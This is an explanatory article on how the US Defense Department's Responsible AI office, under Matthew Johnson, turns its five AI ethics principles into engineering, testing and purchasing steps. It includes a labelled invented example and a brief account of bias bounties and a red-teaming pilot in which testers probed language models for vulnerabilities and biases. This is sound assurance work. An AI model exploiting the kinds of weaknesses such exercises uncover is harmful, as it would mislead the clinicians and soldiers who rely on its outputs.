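# Matthew Johnson on putting the US Defense Department's AI ethics principles into practice and earning warfighter trust

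## Who is Matthew Johnson, and which principles was the Pentagon trying to apply?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five ethical principles requiring its artificial intelligence to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each principle is about a sentence long, and the department has since been working out what they require of the people who design, buy, test and operate its systems. It calls this work Responsible AI. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has led the work at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is in charge of the department's AI. Since 2023 he has explained in talks, panels and interviews how to turn the principles into engineering and purchasing practice, and has argued that doing so helps the military. Since September 2025 DoD has also used the name Department of War,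 which appears in some of the documents below.

The principles have to cover a wide range of software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit agency of Congress, uses Maven as its main example. Maven, a project from 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Other cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks on its own. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

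### Johnson's career

Johnson has a BA in cognitive science from Yale, then an MPhil and a PhD from Cambridge. The PhD is in philosophy. The MPhil is in cognitive science according to CDAO's official 2025 biography, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, but in social psychology according to a University of Pennsylvania speaker page. Before joining DoD, Johnson was a research fellow at Oxford and consulted for Google AI. Both biographies list human cognition, human-machine teaming and AI ethics among Johnson's specialties. That background shows in a 2025 keynote, in which Johnson credited social scientists with helping to ensure that tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

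Johnson's first DoD title on record is senior technical adviser for Responsible AI, which appears in GovCIO Media's 2023 video *Combatting AI Bias in Defense* and again that November in Cooley's *The Age of Principled AI*, a law firm's summary of a panel discussion. Johnson then became acting chief, the title on Potomac Officers Club's undated speaker page, *Matthew Johnson*. The page is probably from around November 2023 or later, because it also names Johnson as chief architect of the RAI Toolkit, a web tool for AI projects that DoD released that month. By September 2025, Johnson had the full title of chief. Outside the department, Johnson has represented the United States on NATO's Data and AI Review Board and led working groups on AI risk and AI assurance for the council of federal chief AI officers.

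The latest firm date for Johnson in the post is 17 September 2025, when Johnson gave a keynote as Chief of Responsible AI at a workshop of the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university-based centre that does research for DoD. SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2025* (2025) confirms the event, the dates and the title. There is weaker evidence from that December in the agenda for an AI security conference, National Cryptologic Foundation's *Convening to Act* (2025), which lists Johnson on a 4 December panel with a DoD affiliation but no job title. An undated biography on the foundation's site, National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, describes Johnson as Chief of Responsible AI "for the U.S. Department of War". The department took up that name only in September 2025, so the biography must be from then or later.

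The two biographies describe Johnson's division differently, which may matter. In CDAO's version, the division exists to put Responsible AI and the ethical principles into practice. In the later one, it assesses and assures AI systems and leads "Frontier AI Red Teaming", which means trying to make the most advanced models fail in order to find their weaknesses. The later biography does not mention the ethical principles. A short speaker biography is weak evidence of a policy change, but it does suggest how the division wanted to present itself by then.

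Whether Johnson still held the post in 2026 is unclear. Nine officials appeared on CDAO's *Leadership*, a page from 2026, and Johnson was not among them. The page covered only the top of the office, down to its deputies and the directors of two large programs, so the absence of a division chief is no sign of a departure. Then, on 13 November 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website named just two people, the head of the office and the principal deputy. (The older name, CDAO, is the one used here.)

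As of February 2026, the division had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the division's restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

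### The five principles

Drew Brooks, the lead scientist for Responsible AI tools at DoD, presented the principles on a slide in a talk about the division's work (Brooks, in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*). Each entry below paraphrases the slide, then gives an unofficial explanation of what the principle means for a project.

- Responsible: DoD personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. A project needs identifiable people who answer for its decisions, and they cannot pass the blame for a bad outcome to the software.
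- Equitable: The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. A team has to look for the people, places or conditions on which its system does worse, and act on what it finds. The word "unintended" is important here, because a target recognition system discriminates by design. Its whole job is to tell one kind of object from another.
- Traceable: The relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how developers built it and of how it operates, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit. A project has to keep records good enough for someone outside the team to reconstruct where the data came from and why the designers chose as they did.
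- Reliable: Every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Good results in one job are no warrant for another, and a single round of tests before delivery does not suffice.
- Governable: Engineers design a system to do its intended job while being able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it must be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in ways nobody intended. That calls for monitoring, and for an off switch that works in the field.

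Few people in the department would object to these principles, but they are hard to apply. Suppose a project is buying software that finds vehicles in drone footage. An engineer can't tell from the second principle whether it counts as bias if the software does worse in snow than in sand, or worse on civilian trucks than on military ones. The engineer also can't tell how large the difference may be before the team has to fix it. The fourth principle is similarly unclear about whether a new camera, or a new region of the world, amounts to a new use that needs fresh tests.

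A contracting officer, the official who signs agreements with vendors, is even worse off. A contract needs terms that bidders can price and that the government can show the winner has failed to meet. "Minimize unintended bias" is too vague for that, but a contract could limit how many more vehicles the software may miss in snow than in clear weather, measured on footage the vendor has never seen. To write that limit, someone has to know that snow is a likely weak point, pick a number, get the footage and pay for the test.

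The principles can also conflict. If the vehicle finder shuts itself down at the first odd reading, it is easier to govern but less reliable for the unit that depends on it. Full records of the training data help auditors but may also help spies. The principles are five sentences with no order of priority, so they cannot settle such cases.

The principles, with good reason, don't set thresholds for each system. They have to cover hundreds of systems, and an error rate that suits target recognition would mean nothing for a tool that drafts memos. Somebody therefore has to work out what the principles require in each case. Brooks defined Responsible AI as this work of turning values into "concrete actions, processes, metrics, and benchmarks" that fit the use at hand, and of handling the trade-offs along the way.

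### From the principles to the Pathway

DoD put the principles into practice in stages. The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles in a February 2020 memorandum, which also put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's predecessor, in charge of coordinating their implementation. The department had little else in place to apply them at that point.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles in a second memorandum, which established Responsible AI as the department's way of applying them. It came with six priority areas, or tenets. In Brooks's summary they are:

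1. Responsible AI governance: modernize the structures that provide continuous oversight.
2. Warfighter trust: achieve justified confidence through training and education, and through testing, evaluation, verification and validation.
3. AI product and acquisition life cycle: identify and reduce risks from the first design through to use.
4. Requirements validation: make sure that AI systems match operational needs.
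5. Responsible AI ecosystem: build a shared understanding with partners at home and abroad.
6. AI workforce: build, train, equip and retain people who can do all this.

The change from 2020 is larger than it looks, because most of the principles describe what a good AI system or project would be like, while the tenets describe the work of an organisation, such as oversight, testing, buying and hiring. Most large bureaucracies already have departments for that work. A chief of testing may not know how to apply "reliable" but does know what it means to be responsible for a test program.

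Johnson keeps returning to the second tenet in his talks. "Warfighter" is the US military's word for the service member who uses a system in operations, and "justified confidence" means trust that matches the evidence of how a system performs in the use at hand. Under this tenet, the department committed to earning trust through training and tests, so simply telling troops to trust a system would not be enough.

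The fourth tenet may be the most practical of the six. In military purchasing, a requirement is the formal statement of what a system must do. Vendors build to it and testers test against it, so a principle that is left out of the requirements has little effect on the product. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed 10 DoD components (the services, agencies and other parts of the department), each of which answered about one AI project. For four of the 10 projects, respondents said that no requirements matched the tenets, EconoTimes reported. GAO warned that the sample was too small to show how common the problem is across the department.

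The third stage was the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022, which broke the six tenets down into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to particular offices. Many were orders to produce the tools, processes and resources that a project would need to apply the principles at each stage of its life. CDAO was to supply guidance and policy while the components did most of the implementation, and GAO notes that the components also had to identify the people and resources for it. According to CDAO officials, one of the first lines of effort the components completed was appointing Responsible AI leads to work on the others.

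Progress after that was mixed. In April 2026, nearly four years later, CDAO's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines as unfinished, according to EconoTimes. The department had adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026 that prioritized speed.

Even a finished Pathway would not fully close the gap, because its 64 lines are tasks for offices. An engineer building a vehicle finder, or an official writing a contract, would learn from it which office was due to produce a tool for them, but would then have to wait for the tool. Johnson's talks are about this last step, from the department's plan to the individual project, and the RAI Toolkit is the division's main attempt to take that step.

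### What survives of the talks

Johnson's public appearances are few, and most of them survive only in part.

| Date | Occasion | What survives | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GovCIO Media video on bias, with James Bench of the contractor Maximus | Video and a short description | Johnson's in the video; the outlet's in the description |
| November 2023 | Panel hosted by Booz Allen and Fast Company | Summary by Cooley | A law firm's paraphrase |
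| January 2024 | Statement to the press | Short quotations | Johnson's |
| February 2024 | Symposium session with Cdr. Michael Hanna | Slides | The team's |
| April 2024 | Interview with the news site DefenseScoop | Article | Johnson's where quoted |
| January 2025 | Statement to the press | Short quotations | Johnson's |
| 17 September 2025 | Keynote at the SERC workshop in Washington | Slides and a summary | Slides posted under Johnson's name; the organisers' paraphrase |
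| 4 December 2025 | National Cryptologic Foundation panel | Agenda entry | None |

The interview and the two press statements are the most reliable sources for what Johnson himself has argued, though they are brief and a reporter or press officer chose the extracts. The slides give far more detail about method, but they are a team's work. In August 2024, Brooks gave a webinar for CSIAC, a DoD information centre on cybersecurity, using nearly the same slides as the February session, so the slides are best read as the division's position.

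The 2023 sources need the most care. The outlet's page for the bias video promises principles to "eradicate bias" in defense data. This is a much bolder aim than the DoD principle of minimizing unintended bias, and it would be unfair to hold Johnson to it. Cooley's summary of the November panel attributes only one announcement to Johnson, that a public online tool for applying responsible AI principles would be available "very soon". The summary also discusses using DoD's budget of some $900 billion to encourage AI that reflects American values. That is consistent with what Johnson has argued elsewhere, but Cooley doesn't attribute it to anyone, and there were three other people on the panel.

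SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026) gives a fuller account of the 2025 keynote, paraphrasing it in about a page and a half. According to the report, Johnson spoke mainly about how to formalize, automate and scale up AI assurance, which means showing with evidence that a system is fit for its use. Johnson also described an approach that the organisers call "guardrails and guidelines", in which DoD interprets its existing cybersecurity and safety requirements for AI instead of writing new rules. This approach accommodates how engineers and contracting officers work, since they already have to meet those requirements.

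## How does Johnson propose to turn the principles into engineering and purchasing steps?

Johnson mainly proposes using the RAI Toolkit, a website that takes an AI project through a long series of questions and points to software, templates and guidance for dealing with them. Three months after its release in November 2023, Johnson and Hanna (2024) presented it in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* as a way to make the Pathway's many products easy to find, use and combine. It was then a first working version that lacked many planned features. For example, the team was still developing a dashboard for tracking risks across programs.

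To build the toolkit, Johnson's team started with the Constitution, executive orders and the five principles, and worked out which types of tools a project would need to comply with them. They also surveyed the tools and standards already available, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the introduction to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, comparing these needs with the available tools showed where no suitable tool existed yet and the division had to build one.

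### The six SHIELD activities

The core of the toolkit is an assessment called SHIELD, whose name stands for six activities:

1. Set foundations: the team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that bear on the project, along with possible harms and opportunities, and starts a list of issues to track.
2. Hone operationalizations: it decides how to measure whether the project meets each principle and deals with each issue.
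3. Improve and innovate: it makes fixes, and looks for improvements beyond the minimum.
4. Evaluate progress: it compares the results with benchmarks.
5. Log for traceability: it checks that the documentation is in order, shares lessons and notes where methods are missing.
6. Detect via continuous monitoring: it watches the system in service for declining performance, and the market for better technology.

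Most of the work of turning principles into engineering steps happens in the second activity. In CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, the part of the assessment for an early stage of a project, the team starts with what users need, restates it as functions the system must perform, and turns each function into technical requirements. If a unit needs the vehicle finder to watch northern roads all year, one function is to detect vehicles on snow, and the matching requirement is a limit on the share of those vehicles it may miss. In the next stage, the team must define how to assess each requirement and set a benchmark for success and failure, according to CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment*.

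Statements of Concern connect the six activities. Each is a sentence or two about one risk or opportunity, with an estimate of its impact and likelihood. The team also proposes how to deal with it and how to keep its priority up to date. The statement stays on the project's list for the life of the system, so people running the software years later can see what worried its designers.

Items in the assessment link to a searchable database of more than 70 tools. The tools are software (to detect bias in data, for instance), document templates and checklists. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* describes the entries as examples, mostly open-source, that DoD does not endorse. CDAO planned to replace many of them with the department's own tools. In the meantime, an engineer who wants to use a tool still has to get it through the normal software approval process.

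Each item also has a RASCI matrix, a standard management tool for dividing up work. It names the person responsible for doing the task, the person accountable for it (who gives final approval), those who support the work, those the team must consult first, and those it must keep informed. Johnson and Hanna list about 20 roles, from mission commander to data steward. Users can filter the questions by role, so a data scientist can skip those for lawyers. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* adds that program managers don't have to know everything about a program or chase experts for answers.

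The last element is a set of questions labeled "GATE", which a team should settle before moving to the next stage of a project. Johnson and Hanna divide a project's life into intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. The gates are only recommendations, and the toolkit often leaves the pass mark to the project team, on the grounds that the team knows its own field. A team that is behind schedule can therefore choose a pass mark it already meets.

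### Rating risks with DAGR

A team can use the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which Hanna and Johnson presented alongside SHIELD, to decide which concerns matter most. DAGR treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence. The simplest such function multiplies the two. For example, if a team scores both from one to five, a likely failure (four) with moderate consequences (three) gets 12 out of 25.

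Multiplying gives a rare disaster (one times five) the same score as a constant nuisance (five times one). This is a known weakness, so a team has to look at the two scores as well as the total. CDAO lets teams rate risks in words or numbers, and has them rate the risk that remains after a fix, called residual risk.

In DAGR, Johnson and Hanna include an adjustment for interrelated AI systems, whose risk they treat as a function of relative dependency. A fault in one system matters more if a second system relies on its output and has no other source to check it against. They describe these relationships as shifting and running in both directions, so a team has to revisit its ratings when either system changes.

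Two lists help a team avoid overlooking risks:

- STOPES stands for social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. It prompts the team to think about the system's surroundings, including effects on other countries and on civilians.
- DISARM stands for data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operations. It covers the parts of an AI project where trouble can start, and CDAO suggests using it to decide which risks to tackle first.

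### What satisfies each principle

The table matches each principle with documents and checks from the toolkit. The Department of Defense states the match for "governable," and Johnson and Hanna link data and model cards to traceability. The other matches are interpretations based on the wording of the principles.

| Principle | What a project produces or checks |
|---|---|
| Responsible | A named person accountable for each task; a procedure for automated decisions that need human approval |
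| Equitable | A search for undersampled groups or conditions; bias tests on the data and the model; separate error rates for subgroups |
| Traceable | A data card on where the data came from and how the team processed it; a model card on the model's limitations |
| Reliable | Bounds of use that users can understand; benchmarks for every requirement; monitoring in service |
| Governable | Estimates of how certain the system is; detection of unfamiliar inputs; a way to roll back or stop the system |

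The example for "governable" is a project that detects and tracks objects. The Department of Defense recommends tools that estimate whether the system is competent to judge a given case. Some measure the system's uncertainty, while others use out-of-distribution detection to flag inputs that differ from the training data. These tools address only the part of the principle about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, so the project still needs a way to switch the system off.

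The team has more to decide under the "equitable" principle, because it has to choose a definition of fairness before it can test for bias. A vehicle detector might miss the same share of civilian and military trucks but raise far more false alarms about civilian ones. Whether that is fair depends on what the unit does with the alerts.

### A worked example

The following example and its figures are invented. A project is building a classifier that finds vehicles in drone footage. A unit will use it to check roads before convoys set out, including in winter.

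While exploring the data, the team asks whether any conditions are undersampled, and finds that only 2% of the training images show snow. A trial confirms the problem. The classifier misses 8% of vehicles in clear weather and 30% in snow. The team writes a Statement of Concern:

> The classifier misses many vehicles in snow, probably because few of its training images show snow. An analyst who relies on it could report an occupied road as empty. The impact is high, and the likelihood is high in winter.

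The team next works out the DAGR rating. It scores likelihood at four and consequence at five because a convoy could drive into an ambush, and multiplies them to get 20 out of 25. It then checks which other systems depend on the classifier. A route-planning tool uses the classifier's output. If the tool has no other source, it will also miss 30% of the vehicles. If it also receives radar data that reveal two-thirds of the missed vehicles, it will miss only 10%. The team finds no radar feed, so the high rating applies to the planning tool too.

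Using STOPES, the team identifies an operational risk to the convoy and a social risk to civilians, whose vehicles the classifier can also miss. Using DISARM, it traces the problem to the data, so a faster computer or tighter security would not help.

CDAO's questions allow four responses to a risk: avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept it. The team decides to mitigate this one by collecting snowy footage and retraining the model, because avoiding it by banning the classifier in snow would leave the unit without it for the whole winter. The team also adds a detector that flags unfamiliar scenes for an analyst to check without relying on the classifier. The extra work for analysts becomes a new Statement of Concern.

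The team measures the share of vehicles the classifier misses in snow, using footage kept out of training, and sets a limit of 10%. It also has to limit false alarms, because a classifier could avoid every miss by labelling every snowdrift as a vehicle.

The size of the test matters as well. If the classifier misses 8 of 100 vehicles, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be above 10%. If it misses 80 of 1,000, the margin is under two points and the result is good enough. (This assumes independent sightings. A thousand frames of the same parked truck would prove very little.)

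The program manager is accountable and signs off on the result. A data scientist is responsible for the new footage and the retraining, with support from the data steward. The team consults the mission commander on how many misses a convoy can tolerate and a test specialist on how to measure them, and it keeps the analysts informed.

The gate comes between testing and deployment. The classifier passes if:

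- a test on at least 1,000 vehicles in snow shows, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 10%;
- false alarms stay within the agreed limit;
- the detector for unfamiliar scenes works;
- the data and model cards record the new footage and the results.

If the classifier fails, the team can revisit the data or narrow the defined use to exclude snow. If it passes, the likelihood score falls to two. The consequence score stays at five because missing a vehicle is just as dangerous, so the residual risk is 10. The Statement of Concern therefore remains open, and the unit repeats the measurement each winter.

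### Versions for generative AI and for buyers

In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna planned several specialised versions of the toolkit. The version for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, came out that December. It supports a department memorandum on governing generative AI and has its own assessments and tools, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

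CDAO also planned a version for acquisition staff, and promised in its executive summary that it would include standardized contract language "in the near future". That April, Johnson confirmed in an interview for DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews* that his team was working on it. There is no sign that CDAO has published it since, but the team may still have finished it, because Johnson also said that not every version would be public.

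Standard clauses would spare contracting officers from drafting new terms for each purchase. Besides capping the miss rate in snow, they could require the vendor to supply a data card and to let the government repeat its own test after every update. The existing toolkit covers some of this, with a stage for choosing a vendor and a question about a project's plans for overseeing vendors, but contracting officers still have to write the clauses.

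### Autonomous weapons reviews

DoD policy does require certain weapons projects to show that they are consistent with the principles. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

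The officials check seven conditions at each review. For weapons with AI, the sixth is consistency with the principles and the Pathway. Plans to ensure consistency are enough before development, but before fielding the officials must verify that the AI's deployment and use will be consistent.

The directive also assigns CDAO and the department's research and engineering chief to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles, which implies that the principles are not testable as they stand.

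Johnson's team was developing a resource to help projects show that they met the sixth condition. He told DefenseScoop that the reviews are compulsory but that the resource was "voluntary" and "optional". It would work much like the public toolkit, using assessments and checklists to lead a project to suitable tools. The project could then gather the results into a package for the reviewers, which could also cover the other conditions. The team also planned mock reviews to refine the paperwork, and Johnson expected the finished version to be classified.

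Johnson also started with weapons because the directive, as he described it, was the first policy with a review process that requires projects to demonstrate consistency with the principles. His team wanted to learn from it whether this requirement helps missions succeed and whether future policies should include it.

The sixth condition was still in force in June 2026, but on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text or whether that text keeps the condition. As late as 24 July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing over how the department should revise its definitions.

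The new directive may well loosen the rules. Earlier in 2026, the department adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the order behind it implied that officials would reassess existing restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. If the new directive drops the sixth condition, weapons projects will lose their clearest reason to use Johnson's package.

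### Is it just voluntary paperwork?

A sceptical program manager could object that the toolkit is a long questionnaire that nobody has to fill in. The Department of Defense concedes that it is optional, stating in the introduction that the toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own. Teams can skip it without breaking any rule, and busy teams tend to skip optional work.

Johnson acknowledges in his slides that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, so his design principles include "lightweight" and "modular." Users see only the questions for their role or stage, and can use individual tools without the rest. A "LITE" version contains only the gate questions.

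These features help mostly on large projects with many specialists. Filtering by role saves little work for a single developer who holds every role. The Department of Defense still advises even "teams of one" to go thoroughly through all the steps and roles. One question in the ideation stage covers risks to society, the environment, and political and economic structures, including second- and third-order effects. A developer building a modest tool on a deadline is unlikely to answer it well. The LITE version is more realistic for such a team.

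Johnson argues that the toolkit can replace some paperwork. Military projects already face legal reviews, security approvals and, in some cases, weapons reviews, which often cover the same ground. For example, the same results from the snow test could support a security approval, a legal review and the sixth condition of a weapons review. Johnson told DefenseScoop that his team wanted to remove as many redundant answers as possible from the weapons package. The slides include a more ambitious proposal for a single template that would combine the toolkit with other required documents. But if each office still insists on its own form, the toolkit will be one more document to complete.

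## What would give a warfighter good reason to trust an AI system?

A full set of toolkit answers does little to help an analyst who has to decide whether to believe the software while a convoy waits. In *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, the slides for the 2025 keynote, Johnson writes that Responsible AI ensures that AI systems do what they should, that they don't do what they shouldn't, and that warfighters trust them.

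Testers can establish whether a vehicle finder detects trucks, and whether it avoids false alarms when there are none, without asking soldiers. But soldiers' trust in the software may not match how well it works. They may leave a good system unused or come to trust a bad one.

People should have justified confidence in an AI system, meaning trust that matches the evidence. *Responsible AI*, a page on the US Department of Defense's AI site, refers to justified confidence "in the technology and its employment", which covers both the software and how a unit uses it.

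### Too much trust and too little

People may rely on a system more than its record warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, leads to disuse.

Take the invented vehicle classifier from the worked example, before its retraining. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 84 of every 100 vehicles in clear weather and 80 of every 100 in snow. Leaving false alarms aside, the results depend on when the analyst accepts the classifier's answer:

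| The analyst accepts the classifier | Found in clear weather | Found in snow | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 92 | 70 | 162 |
| Never | 84 | 80 | 164 |
| Half the time, at random | 88 | 75 | 163 |
| Only in clear weather | 92 | 80 | 172 |

This analyst finds 10 fewer vehicles through overtrust and eight fewer through disuse. An analyst who accepts the classifier at random half the time relies on it exactly as often as one who accepts it only in clear weather, but finds nine fewer vehicles. If a survey asked both how much they trusted the classifier, they might well give the same answer. The amount of trust is therefore a poor measure of whether trust is justified.

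Disuse has cost lives. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's automated combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In a milder case, test pilots in an air combat AI program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

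Overtrust may be harder to correct, because people can become more prone to it as the system improves. Someone who has watched a classifier get 500 images right has little reason to look closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

An analyst who has stopped worrying about the classifier may also have stopped checking it, which complicates one of the benefits the division claims for assurance. Johnson and Hanna say assurance lowers cognitive load, since warfighters who worry less about their tools can concentrate on the mission.

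### How testing supplies the evidence

CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes a testing stage in which a team tests every part of a system, from the sensor to the model, first separately and then together. A good model may still fail if a drone compresses its video more heavily than the training footage. The team then tries to disrupt the system with natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, corrupted data and human error. CDAO suggests red teaming, bounties (prizes for people who find faults) and fuzzing, which means feeding software odd inputs until something breaks. The team also checks whether users understand the outputs.

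Operational testing comes next, on the hardware and in the setting the unit will use. At this stage CDAO also has teams train users in the system's limits and errors, then evaluate whether the training worked. The evaluation is essential because an analyst who was briefed on the classifier's limits in snow may still accept its answers there.

After fielding, the team watches for drift, a gradual change in conditions or data that can make a model less accurate. It also watches for unplanned uses and for deskilling, in which people who rely on software lose the ability to do the job themselves. Deskilling can change how much trust is justified. If the analyst in the table lost skill and found only 65 vehicles in snow, accepting the classifier's output would become the better choice, even though the classifier had not improved. CDAO tells teams to keep collecting measures of trust and warns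 that large changes to an autonomous weapon can require a new senior review under Directive 3000.09.

All this evidence can go into an assurance case, a documented argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Johnson presents documenting one as part of what the toolkit is for. For the retrained classifier, the claim might be that analysts can rely on it to check roads before winter convoys. The argument would need at least these steps:

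- The classifier misses no more than 10% of vehicles in snow. The evidence is the test on 1,000 vehicles.
- Analysts catch many of the remaining misses. The evidence is a trial in which they worked with footage containing known errors.
- The unit will notice if performance falls. The evidence is a monitoring plan and a named person who carries it out.

If nobody ran the trial with analysts, the case would show that the software is good and leave open whether people use it well.

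Jane Pinelis, then CDAO's chief of AI assurance, said in CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that stakeholders need different levels of assurance, arguments and evidence. An official approving the purchase may want the full statistics, while an analyst mostly needs to know when to doubt the software. According to DNV's *AssuranceOps*, which promotes a commercial remedy, teams that write assurance cases late and maintain them by hand often update them only sporadically, so the arguments no longer match the system.

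### Why a result holds only for the defined use

Under the reliable principle, DoD tests a system within its defined uses. That limit makes statistical sense because test results apply only to similar conditions. A miss rate from 1,000 vehicles on snowy roads can't be used to estimate the miss rate in a desert, with a new camera, or against an enemy who has started hiding trucks under white sheets. CDAO acknowledged in a 2022 sheet that the technology is too complex to test under all operating conditions.

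Even within the defined use, an average can hide a failure. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist, gave an example at a 2022 workshop on the Army's use of AI, summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). He described conformal prediction, a method in which software gives a set of possible answers, such as "truck or bus", instead of a single one. Developers use examples with known answers to set a threshold for what goes into each set, so that, say, 95% of the sets contain the right answer.

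The 95% is an average over all images. If snowy images make up less than 5% of the total, the software could be wrong on every one of them and still meet its target. Roth's remedy is to check the 95% separately for each group that matters, which works only if someone has thought to check snowy images as a group. The guarantee also doesn't apply when new data differ from the old.

Testers usually know from experience which groups matter. At the same workshop, Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that radar has had 80 years of small changes, tests and operator experience. AI has little such history, so testers have less idea of where to look.

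### Three difficulties and two crowdsourced tests

In the keynote slides, Johnson names three difficulties for AI assurance: the technology changes fast, there are too few people to assure it, and the methods and tests for alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend) are still new. Johnson's responses are to crowdsource, automate and draw on several disciplines.

Automation helps most with tests that need repeating. Once a team has footage labeled with the right answers, a computer can rerun the test after every update at little cost. A psychologist might warn that soldiers' answers to a questionnaire about trust may not match what they do with the software's advice. Crowdsourcing brings in testers who aren't full-time department employees, and Johnson's division has tried it publicly.

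The first attempt was a bias bounty, which ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024. Members of the public, who needed no coding experience, looked for biased output from open-source chatbots, according to Inside Defense. DoD offered $24,000 in prizes, and the companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd scored the entries. The bounty covered only bias against groups that federal law protects, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, so errors that affected everyone equally did not qualify.

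At the launch, Johnson said the team was committed to ensuring that DoD's AI systems are "safe, secure, reliable and bias free". Being bias free goes well beyond the equitable principle. A bounty can't show that a chatbot is free of bias, because a month without a finding may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt. It is unclear what this bounty found. CDAO said a second would soon follow.

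The other exercise was closer to a real military use. In January 2025 the department announced the results of a red-teaming pilot in military medicine, run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular language models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy, and the organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias. The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*.

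Johnson called the pilot an "essential pathfinder" that would generate a large amount of test data and validate ways to reduce the risks, Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk. But the published count of findings, about four per participant, doesn't give clinicians a way to judge how far to trust any of the models.

The public accounts leave out the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. 800 failures would be alarming in 2,000 attempts, but in 80,000 the rate would be 1%. Even if the rate were known, ordinary users might see a higher or lower one, because the participants were looking for failures. A summary that omits a drug allergy also counts the same as one that gets a patient's rank wrong, and the same flaw may be counted many times. The count doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problems or whether the fixes worked. Because the department didn't name the models, a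 hospital can't tell whether the product it is considering was one of them.

The department promised two products that would help. Benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of test cases, could turn the findings into failure rates for each vendor's model. A playbook would let other parts of DoD run their own exercises. Neither the products nor the detailed results appear to be public, though the department may be using all of them internally.

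### How soldiers come to trust AI

Better evidence will lead to justified confidence only if soldiers respond to it. Studies suggest that they do, but that they also respond to other things.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.59 for systems of moderate precision and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more if humans had some control over it, if it gathered intelligence instead of carrying out strikes, and if it was subject to international regulation. Tests can demonstrate precision. Regulation doesn't make a system more accurate, although officers may reasonably take it as a sign that outsiders have checked the system. The officers were reacting to short descriptions and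 never had to judge whether a claim of precision was true.

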